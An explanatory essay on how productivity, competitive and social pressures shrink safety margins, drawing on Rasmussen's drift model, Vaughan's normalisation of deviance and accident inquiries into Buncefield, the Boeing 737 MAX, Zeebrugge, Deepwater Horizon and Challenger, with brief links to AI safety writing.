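# How social, productivity and competitive pressures lead organisations to take unsafe risks

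## The three pressures and the safety margins they act on

Organisations that run dangerous technology, such as oil depots, airlines and companies that train powerful AI models, try to keep a safety margin, which is the distance between how they normally work and the point at which the work causes serious harm. The margin includes physical things, such as empty space at the top of a tank, and the time, tests and staff needed to maintain it, including people with the authority to stop the work. Margins cost money and slow work down, so there is always a reason to trim them. Writers on AI safety, borrowing from older research on industrial accidents, distinguish three pressures on these margins: productivity, competitive and social.

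Filling a storage tank with petrol is a simple case. Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, could hold 6 million litres. As the petrol rose, a gauge could set off three alarms in turn, all below the brim. An independent switch higher up was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically if filling continued past the alarms. The margin was the empty space above each of these levels, plus the attention of the supervisor at the screen.

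*Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards, describes what happened to that margin. At 3.05 on the morning of 11 December 2005, the gauge froze while the tank was still filling. The switch did not work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and soon after six the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. When storage space ran short, they occasionally let the level rise past the highest of the three alarms. A neighbouring tank had once operated for at least nine months without an independent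 switch. Deliveries had continued through these earlier lapses without an accident.

A safety margin can also shrink without anyone changing it directly. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. Space that takes an hour to fill at the lower rate takes about 37 minutes at the higher one.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general explanation for why such things pass unnoticed. Hazardous plants have several overlapping defences, so breaching one of them has "no immediate, visible effect". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tank has three defences and each fails independently on one filling in a hundred. All three then fail together once in a million fillings. Removing one defence raises that to once in ten thousand, a hundredfold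 increase in risk. Yet a depot that fills the tank daily would wait 27 years, on average, before the remaining two failed together, and it would benefit from the saving every day until then. Real defences are rarely so independent. At Buncefield, staff relied on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was dead, so they were still dependent on the gauge.

A thin safety margin is most dangerous when the people working within it don't know how thin it is. Rasmussen thought that working close to a limit people can see may be safer than requiring very large margins, which tend to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

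### Telling the pressures apart

Productivity pressure is the demand, from inside the organisation or from its owners, for more output, sooner or at lower cost. Safety researchers usually call it production pressure. Throughput at the Buncefield depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, largely because the terminal next door closed in 2002 and the depot absorbed its trade. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours in a week. Anyone who resists this kind of pressure risks missing a deadline, going over budget or perhaps losing a bonus.

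The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* gives a useful list of signs of production pressure, such as deadlines that rest on optimistic assumptions and leaders who grow less strict about procedures when work falls behind. But it defines production pressure as an imbalance between production and safety, so the pressure always compromises safety by definition, when that question should be settled by evidence. Hashemian (2024), in *Production Pressure in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, describes it as the drive to maximise output and efficiency, "often at the expense of safety", which leaves open whether the pressure compromises safety in a given case.

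Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, funds, staff or standing to rivals who move faster or spend less on safety. It can arise before any rival has cut back on safety. A careful organisation risks its position relative to others, so how much it loses by keeping a given safety margin depends on what those others do. A company that tests for six months loses little ground if every competitor does the same, but it may lose the whole market if none of them does.

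Social pressure is the pull to go along with colleagues, superiors, the public or powerful outsiders. People who resist it risk losing approval, and often their careers. It acts most directly on one part of the safety margin, the people who are able to say no. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) gives an example from the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people. Career officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, documented cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging.

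A rough way to tell the three pressures apart is to ask what would remove them. Competitive pressure would disappear if every rival had to follow the same rule. Productivity pressure would remain even without rivals, because the owners would still want more output from fewer resources. Social pressure would keep people quiet even if no money were at stake.

The test often gives more than one answer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's competition with Airbus's new A320neo for efforts to cut costs, hold the schedule and keep the production line moving. An engineer on the 737 MAX programme would have faced a deadline and a budget that were both partly due to that competition. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, also mentioned a wish to deliver profits for Wall Street. The committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737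 MAX* (2020), treats competitive pressure as part of Boeing's history and gives production pressure its own chapter. Separating the pressures matters for remedies, because a rule that binds all manufacturers can ease a hurry caused by a rival but won't do much about owners who want a higher return.

Whether Boeing was in much of a hurry is disputed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the aviation website AirlineRatings challenged it in *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* According to that rebuttal, the MAX took five years to develop, longer than any other Boeing derivative and longer than the entirely new 747 and 777. That counts against a simple story of haste, but it does little to weaken the allegation about cost cutting, because a company can cut costs during a long project too.

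Some of what reduces safety margins fits none of the three pressures. Supervisors at Buncefield resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. The judge who sentenced the companies remarked that cost cutting as such had not been a major feature of the prosecution's case, and he attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

### Where the list comes from, and which way each pressure pushes

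The three pressures entered AI safety writing as part of a longer list. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author compiled 14 factors that influence hazards in high-risk technology. Along with the pressures, these include alarm fatigue and the size of the safety team. The list draws on researchers with differing views, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system, and the political scientist Todd La Porte, who studied organisations that seemed to avoid them. It is best read as an unweighted checklist.

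In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) treated productivity and competition pressures as harmful to safety and social pressure as mostly helpful. They wrote that the first two can lead teams to cut corners, ignore troubling signs or race to the bottom. They listed social pressure with rules and regulations among the things that "often help" to correct failures after the event and to encourage safer behaviour. They offered no data for either claim.

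Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), changes the list again. It keeps social and competitive pressure but replaces productivity pressure with "safety costs", meaning the money, time and performance lost to safety measures. The two terms describe much the same conflict, since demands for output and safety costs both push managers towards less caution. On social pressure, Hendrycks argues that public concern brings scrutiny and public indifference lets organisations relax, but acknowledges that social attitudes can also press an organisation to reach its goals quickly.

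Social pressure can push people towards safety or towards risk, depending on whose approval they seek and what those others want. A worried public and an impatient superior can put conflicting pressure on the same engineer at the same time. If Hendrycks and Mazeika are right that social pressure for safety works mainly after failures, it tends to come late.

The other two pressures can also push organisations towards safety. Airlines compete hard, but as Hendrycks notes, an airline without a strong safety record would not be a viable business. Overworked supervisors at Buncefield brought a small alarm clock into the control room to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one asked for a back-up switch. The strain led them to try to add safety margin, though these attempts were not enough. A claim that a pressure lowered safety in a particular organisation therefore needs evidence from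 that organisation.

### What the evidence can show

Accident inquiries are the richest source of evidence. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of documents, and nobody outside Boeing could have reconstructed its decisions without records like these. But inquiries study organisations where things went wrong, and investigators who know the outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, an error called hindsight bias. Rasmussen also worried that it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule after an accident, because hardly anyone follows work instructions to the letter (civil servants can stage a strike by doing so). Deadlines are about as common as broken rules, so finding that there was one before an accident does little by itself to show that it contributed.

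Statistical studies can include organisations where nothing went wrong. Steyrer, Schiffinger and Huber (2013), in *Attitude is everything?*, compared intensive care units and found that production pressure impaired patient safety, but less so in units with a stronger safety culture. The study covered a single point in time, however, so it is hard to tell whether pressure caused errors, errors caused backlogs, or thin staffing caused both. Pressure is also hard to measure. Hashemian and Triantis (2023), in *Production pressure and its relationship to safety*, systematically reviewed the research and called for better ways to monitor it. Hashemian then built an hourly measure for traffic control at Infrabel, the Belgian rail infrastructure company, by comparing efficiency with safety-related results. This may be useful to a control-room manager, but testing whether pressure harms safety would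 require a measure that doesn't already include the safety results.

Experimenters can assign pressure at random to show its effects, but only over short periods and with stakes far below those of a refinery. Researchers can use formal models to work out what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. This can prove that a race to cut safety is possible, but not that real companies are in one.

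### Five views of why margins shrink or hold

Rasmussen argued that people move work toward the limit of safe operation by saving a little money and effort each day, without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasised how groups learn that when they depart from their own safety standard and nothing bad follows, the departure becomes normal. A more economic view is that competition from rivals makes caution too expensive even for a company that wants to be careful. The least charitable view is that leaders often know the danger and accept it because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Researchers on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations under heavy demand with very few serious accidents, reply that good management can keep the safety margin in place. Participants in a 1989 World Bank workshop discussed organisations that had learned to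 work efficiently and safely close to the limit.

A single accident may fit several of these views, but they differ on whether anyone knew the safety margin was shrinking. Heavier penalties should deter leaders who weigh the risks deliberately, but should do much less for people who never noticed the margin shrinking. Those people need a limit they can see. The views also differ on how much one organisation can do alone, since a company can relax its own deadlines but has no control over its competitors'.

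The hardest disagreement is over whether good management prevents disaster or only postpones it. Some organisations with the best safety records have had several near misses. Hendrycks points out that these may mean the defences held or that the organisations were lucky.

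## The view that demands for output push work toward the danger limit

Rasmussen came to his theory of accidents through engineering. He and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control systems for hazardous plants, then studied the operators, the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and regulators. Often they made one part of a system safer, only for people to adapt in unexpected ways that cancelled the gain. In the model Rasmussen published in 1997, this kind of adaptation is central to major accidents, because small daily savings add up until an ordinary slip is enough to cause a disaster.

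### The forces in the model

Each possible way of running a plant can be thought of as a point on a map. Three boundaries enclose the area where work can go on. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the plant costs more than it earns and closes. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not keep up. The danger limit is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and work that crosses it may end in an accident.

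Two steady forces, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on a plant's operating position. Managers push it away from economic failure by asking for lower costs, and workers push it away from overload by looking for ways to do the job with less effort. Both groups can feel these boundaries, in the accounts or in their own tiredness, and the room that remains is toward the danger limit. According to *Transgressing the boundaries*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on the model, work doesn't generally reach the economic and workload boundaries because people push back from them.

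The preference for less effort can be a sensible response to workload, though it is easily mistaken for laziness. A written procedure usually covers one task, while the person following it has several to do at once. Rasmussen cited studies in which operators repeatedly modified their instructions even in nuclear power stations, where work is among the most tightly controlled. He thought these changes were quite rational given the operators' workload and the time they had.

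The way people do their work varies from day to day. When a colleague is away or a delivery comes late, somebody tries a different method. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a gas. On their own, they would have no overall direction. But people tend to keep a method that saves twenty minutes and drop one that takes longer, so the changes build up in one direction. Rasmussen called the result a migration toward the boundary.

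Safety campaigns push work away from the danger limit. In Rasmussen's diagram, they lead people to treat the limit as nearer than it is, and the gap between the perceived limit and the real one is a margin for error. The gap lasts only as long as the campaign, because the demand for savings never stops. If Rasmussen is right, the gap will close again at a company that campaigns hard after an accident and then loses interest, even if nobody decides to close it.

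Richard Cook and Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals in *Going Solid*. They described a hospital's position on the map as always moving, so a stable hospital is one that keeps the movements small. An annual inspection records only one position, so it can easily miss which way the hospital is moving.

### Why the limit stays out of sight

In an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen called layered defence a fallacy unless managers take special precautions with it. He argued that several layers of protection hide people's mistakes, whereas drivers in the Paris rush hour survive because they see their mistakes at once and can correct them.

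Rasmussen concluded that finding hidden faults sooner helps more than making them rarer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a back-up runs for ten years on average before it fails. If staff find and repair each failure within a week, the back-up is out of action about 0.2 per cent of the time. If that takes a year, it is out of action about 9 per cent of the time. Where safety depends on two such back-ups that fail independently, the delay makes it more than two thousand times likelier that both are out of action at once, although neither fails more often while it is running. A company that inspects less often takes on this kind of added risk, but its accounts show only the money saved.

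Engineers calculate such probabilities before a plant opens, using assumptions about how staff will test and maintain the equipment. Rasmussen wanted operators to monitor those assumptions for the life of the plant. But analysts didn't write their documents for operators, so the people looking for savings had no usable list of what they must not cut. A separate safety department doesn't solve this. When it succeeds, there are no accidents to show for its work, and Rasmussen expected such departments to be the first to suffer under economic pressure.

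When several departments share the same defences, how far one can safely relax its precautions depends on how far the others have already relaxed theirs, which it may not know.

### Separate savings at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen mapped the decisions that led to the accident. Some concerned the ship's stability. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies' routines produced excess loads, and passenger managers had allowed too many passengers aboard. Other decisions concerned how the ship docked and sailed. Operations managers had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew had changed its docking procedure. Managers also kept the crew short of time, and the crew had come to rely on unsafe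 rules of thumb.

Someone counting passengers had little reason to think about berths, nor did someone drawing up a timetable have much reason to think about the weight of trucks. Rasmussen argued that each was trying to run one part of the business cheaply and that nobody's daily work included looking at the whole, although an analyst could draw it on one page after the accident.

Rasmussen went further, arguing that if an extra precaution had prevented the particular slip that triggered the accident, another slip would very likely have triggered it later. Zeebrugge doesn't fit this claim well. The British public inquiry found that captains had earlier asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and that managers ashore had refused. Such lights would have guarded against the same mistake on every later sailing, whatever else was wrong with the company. The request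 also shows that captains had seen at least one danger and reported it. The map is therefore good evidence that separate savings can combine, but weaker evidence that nobody could see the danger.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had designed the well, Transocean supplied the rig and crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 men. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July, according to a teaching case from MIT Sloan (2024).

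The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, blamed a failure of management at all three companies involved. Its lawyers reported in the Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) that BP paid Transocean $533,495 a day for the rig. In a letter quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International in *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions that increased the risk*, a House of Representatives committee said the rig was 43 days late. At the contract rate, that delay amounts to about $23 million in rig fees. With all other expenses included, the project was costing BP about $1.5 million a day, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chart pulled spill commission counsel's report belies conclusions*.

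Three things could hold back the oil and gas: the heavy drilling fluid, called mud, that filled the well; the cement at the bottom; and the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. In the last days, several decisions left the well depending almost entirely on the cement, which nobody had properly checked.

One decision concerned centralisers, devices that hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP's original design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the preferred kind in stock. On 15 April a Halliburton engineer's computer model indicated that six were too few, and a BP manager had 15 more flown out by helicopter. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, objected that the extra ones were the wrong design and might come loose and catch on other equipment. He added that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". BP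 used only the original six. Ten hours of rig time cost about $222,000, but the National Commission thought BP had made the decision because it feared snagging. It also found no conclusive evidence that the missing centralisers caused the blowout.

The cement is a clearer case of haste. Halliburton had mixed it with nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, and three laboratory tests had indicated that the foam was unstable. Its staff changed the test conditions and, at about 2 a.m. on 18 April, began a fourth test, which normally takes 48 hours. They finished pumping the cement into the well at 12.40 a.m. on 20 April, about 80 minutes before that test was due to end.

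BP sent home the technicians who were standing by on the rig to evaluate the cement, because no fluid had leaked into the rock during pumping. That was a good sign but revealed little about whether the cement had sealed. The one direct check left was to lower the pressure in the well and see whether anything flowed in. The readings showed repeatedly that something was flowing in, but the men on the rig found other explanations for the readings and began replacing the mud with much lighter seawater before setting a second cement plug. Many of the engineers ashore knew that the cement job had been difficult, but the crew had mostly not been told, so they were deciding how much to trust the cement without knowing how others had already weakened it.

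The rig had won safety awards, and managers from BP and Transocean were on board that day, partly to recognise its high performance. Rasmussen had warned against inferring safety from such signs. In the 1980s, nuclear industry representatives argued that smooth production was an index of safety, and he said it was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Did cost drive the choices?

The Commission listed nine decisions that raised the risk when a less risky alternative was available. Seven saved time, and the Commission could not tell whether the other two did. This supports Rasmussen less strongly than it appears to, because the Commission had set out to collect examples of decisions that raised risk while potentially saving time. Decisions that saved time were therefore bound to dominate the list. Measuring the effect of time pressure would also require the decisions that saved time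 without adding risk and those where BP accepted delay for safety.

BP had planned to drill to 20,200 feet but stopped at 18,360 because the rock was close to fracturing. To keep the pressure on the rock down, it also pumped the cement slowly, used little of it, and circulated only about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, when cleaning the well thoroughly would have taken 2,760. These choices reduced the risk of fracturing the rock but weakened the cement job. They fit Rasmussen's picture of people managing their own part of the problem, but saving money was not the stated reason for them.

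The Commission could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier alternative because it cost less. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had gone further at a hearing, saying that workers did not cut corners on safety to save money. But soon afterwards the news service Greenwire obtained a chart listing 11 unnecessary decisions that may have increased the danger, the Society of Environmental Journalists reported. BP's choice of steel casing was just as contentious. It preferred a single long string of pipe to a design that was easier to cement but would have cost $7 million to $10 million more, by the House committee's estimate. ProPublica's *Spill panel driven by compulsion to finish well* quotes the Commission's deputy chief counsel as saying that the cheaper design was not a problem in itself but needed more attention.

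Rasmussen's model requires only that savings be accepted more easily than precautions, not that anyone made the conscious choice that the Commission could not establish. The evidence for this is good. None of the nine decisions seems to have had a systematic risk analysis, and the plan for closing the well changed repeatedly in its last two weeks without any formal review. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also criticised the decision to replace the drilling mud with seawater after tests had failed to show that the cement was sound.

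The Commission accepted cheaper methods as long as companies first proved they were equally safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. At Macondo, people who wanted more caution had to make the case for it, and a ten-hour delay counted against them.

### Why experience does not correct the mistake

Suppose that skipping a check saves $100,000 and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. On average, skipping it costs $500,000, five times what it saves. A manager who skips it every week for ten years saves $52 million on checks and has about a 95 per cent chance (0.9999^520) of avoiding the loss, so the manager's record will probably show only the savings.

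The manager could hardly learn from those ten years that skipping the check was a bad idea. Skipping would be worthwhile, on average, if the added chance of disaster were below 1 in 50,000. At exactly 1 in 50,000, the chance of a decade without a loss is about 99 per cent. The manager should therefore expect a decade without a loss whether the saving is sensible or ruinous, and can learn very little from it about which is true.

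An industry can learn from losses that are too rare for a single manager to learn from alone. If 200 managers skip the same check every week and one of them suffers the loss in a typical year, the others can learn from it only if they hear about it. Four months before the Macondo blowout, gas entered the pipe above a well on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the crew had tested the only barrier and declared it sound. That crew shut the well in time, but the company lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that tested barriers can fail, but by its own account the presentation never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

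The example assumes that the manager doesn't know the odds. Rasmussen's model is not really about managers who know the odds and take the risk expecting to have moved on before the loss occurs, leaving others to bear it.

Most people never do this calculation, because they face too many such choices in a day. Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, wrote a 2009 book about this problem, which he called the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Time and information are limited, so people constantly choose between getting something done and making sure of it, and they can't maximise both. They rely on rules of thumb, such as skipping a check because something looks fine, or because somebody else has checked it or will check it later. At Macondo, the engineers ashore sent the cement technicians home and relied on the pressure test, while the men who ran the test assumed from the start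 that the well could not be flowing.

Hollnagel stressed that the many days when work goes well depend on the same shortcuts. Ordering people to be thorough about everything would bring most workplaces to a halt, much as the civil servants' strikes do. The trade-off alone can't explain an accident, because people were making it on every other rig in the Gulf too. The idea of a trade-off is more useful for deciding in advance which few checks nobody may skip.

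### Can the model be wrong?

Cost savings and small adaptations are as common as deadlines and broken rules, so after an accident, an investigator who looks for signs that work had moved toward the danger limit will probably find some. If the model fits every disaster equally well, it does not explain why any particular one happened.

Researchers have simulated Rasmussen's model using system dynamics, a method for tracing how quantities feed back on one another over time, and reproduced the behaviour he described in a variety of scenarios. In the simulation, pressure for better performance shifts the boundary of what the organisation accepts, until it is operating at very high risk of a catastrophe. This shows that the argument is internally consistent, because the forces it describes are enough to produce the drift without anyone intending harm or making a sudden blunder. The simulation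 can't show that those forces were at work in a particular shipping company, because the modellers built them in.

One strength of Rasmussen's model is that some of its claims can be tested. He argued that if engineers widen a safety margin, people will very likely adapt and use up the gain, citing radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. Brooker (2014), writing about the model for software engineers, found this hard to reconcile with the large improvement in road safety since. Skiers who wear helmets don't seem to take significantly greater risks either. The strong form of the claim, that people always use up the whole of an added margin, is wrong because it implies that no safety device ever does any good. A weaker form may still hold, and Brooker thought it worth considering before adding a margin that people can see.

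Another dispute concerns what pressure does to an organisation that is already near the limit. Surfing Complexity contrasts Rasmussen with the safety researcher David Woods, who argues that pressure to be faster and cheaper makes systems brittle, so they cope badly near the edge of what they can handle. Woods wants organisations to build up their ability to adapt in an emergency. Macondo offers some support for this view, since the crew had little training for a blowout on that scale. The two accounts are compatible, but Rasmussen would spend money on showing people where the limit is, while Woods would spend it on improving what they can do when they reach it.

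Measuring drift before anything goes wrong would be the best reply to the criticism that it is seen only in hindsight. Pieter Schaap, in a master's thesis at Lund University, interviewed staff about changes to a process they worked on and plotted the milestones on a version of Rasmussen's diagram as a path showing the direction of change. The method is cheap and can be used without waiting for an accident, but it depends on what people remember and where they think the danger limit lies.

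*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) uses automatic counts to track a software system's movement toward its limits. When one piece of software calls another and gets no answer, it often tries again. A retry may rescue the call, but it also adds load, so a change that helps locally can bring the whole system closer to failure. Krasnovsky's program counts first attempts and retries in ten-second windows, calculates retries as a share of all attempts, and compares that share with a limit the engineers have set. It also keeps the history, which gives the direction of movement and the distance to the nearest limit if that direction holds.

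In two of the test runs, retries made up 16.67 per cent of attempts, against a limit of 50 per cent. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, but an engineer looking only at the current figure would have judged the runs equally safe. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20 per cent for the second run. The calculated distance to the limit shrank from 1.394 to 0.193, in the method's units, although the software was behaving exactly as before. An observer can therefore tell whether the work is moving toward the limit or somebody has moved the limit closer to the work, which is hard to do from memory after an accident.

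This covers only part of Rasmussen's theory, because Krasnovsky left organisational pressures out of the measurements. They can show that a system is drifting, but not that a demand for savings is causing the drift. Engineers chose the limits, and nobody has yet shown that crossing them leads to failures. It is also unclear how much an earlier warning would help. A related experiment that Krasnovsky cites compared a system that prompted earlier intervention with simpler rules for taking the same actions, and the reduction in time spent over the limit was inconclusive.

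## The view that groups learn to treat danger as normal

In Rasmussen's model, people drift toward a limit they cannot see, but the engineers who worked on the American space shuttle could see warning signs. For more than four years before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, they found burnt seals in the shuttles' booster rockets, measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and judged it safe to fly again. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

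In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how groups come to treat danger as normal. Engineers analyse a warning sign and judge it acceptable. If the next flight goes well, their judgement looks correct and sets a precedent. They then compare the next warning sign with that precedent instead of the original standard, so accepting a worse result may require only a small further exception. Earlier decisions are harder to reverse because the people who made them have committed themselves in front of colleagues. Newcomers may object at first, but they tend to give way once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how things are done.

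Warning signs are also harder to recognise at the time than in hindsight. When one flight has damage and the next has none, the problem seems to have been fixed. A bad result in freak conditions seems unlikely to happen again, and damage on nearly every flight starts to seem like a normal part of how the machine works.

### The seals in the boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The company Morton Thiokol built them for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and crews at the launch site stacked them from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, a primary ring to hold back the hot gas and a secondary ring in case the primary failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA and Thiokol had originally expected no hot gas to touch the rings at all.

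A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged, but the design stayed the same. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burnt away 0.053 inches of a primary ring, and the review before the next flight did not mention the damage. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a back-up, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

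Two primary rings burnt on one flight in February 1984, and this time the engineers analysed the damage. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing, a gap of about 5 per cent, had still held in the laboratory, so managers accepted that some erosion would occur. In other tests a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later cited this as a margin of about two and a half over the worst damage yet seen in that type of joint. The margin over the worst damage Thiokol had predicted was only 1.4.

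In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas blew past primary rings and left black soot behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, but added that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". When the matter reached NASA headquarters, an 18-page analysis had been cut to one page that did not mention temperature. The justification on that page relied partly on the back-up ring, which NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982, and cited as its authority the 1984 review, which was itself an earlier exception.

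Then, on a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in another kind of joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until engineers resolve a problem or show that it won't recur, but he waived it for six flights in a row.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy answered that the leak test on that nozzle had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal. But higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Engineers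 knew about this side effect, and having a cause for the erosion probably made it less alarming.

### The flight rate and the people outside NASA

NASA first planned to launch the shuttle up to 60 times a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By 1985 it was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, more than the Presidential Commission thought it could have achieved. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts for its last flight, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles because NASA had put off buying spares. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the reviewers could not know that its seals would come back eroded as well.

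Much of this pressure began outside NASA. In 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian missions and asked for it to become routine and cost-effective. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* quotes the Commission's judgement that reliance on one vehicle created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". Vaughan argues that decisions by Congress and the White House gradually changed a technical culture into a "culture of production". NASA still stopped flights for a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not delay them to study an ambiguous one thoroughly.

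Politicians also wanted seats on the shuttle, and NASA added Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson to crews late in the preparations for their flights. To make room for Nelson, NASA moved an engineer from the Hughes company to Challenger's last flight. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, said that staff had complained about late changes, but that political pressure was so overwhelming that their concerns carried little weight.

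The press and public were watching too. Challenger's crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and on the evening before the launch the CBS newsreader Dan Rather mocked the latest delay. After the accident there were rumours that somebody had pushed to launch in time for the President's State of the Union address. All the key participants in the decision denied under oath that outsiders had intervened, and the Presidential Commission found no evidence that they had. The denials are good evidence that no outsider ordered the launch, but managers may still have considered how another delay would look.

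### The evening of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They arranged a conference call for that evening with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center, the launch site.

Roger Boisjoly, who had warned Thiokol in July that it might lose a flight, explained that cold rubber is slow to spring back into a widening gap. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against flying with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend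 a launch against that advice.

According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, replied that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He argued that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. Someone else noted that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more. He could not put a number on the danger when asked, and said he had been trying to get the data since October.

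Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and each stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly said that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster came back on the line to recommend a launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

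Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would not work. He said "the roles kind of switched", though he did not notice until days afterwards. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the burden of proof decided the outcome. Thiokol did not know how the seals behaved below 53°F, which would normally have been a reason to wait but counted against the objectors once they had to prove their case.

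The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

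### How warnings failed to reach the people who decided

Launch director Gene Thomas, the head of the shuttle programme and the NASA official above them told the Presidential Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Reinartz had chosen not to report the objections to more senior officials. Mulloy regarded the matter as a question for his own level of management, and one that the conference had resolved.

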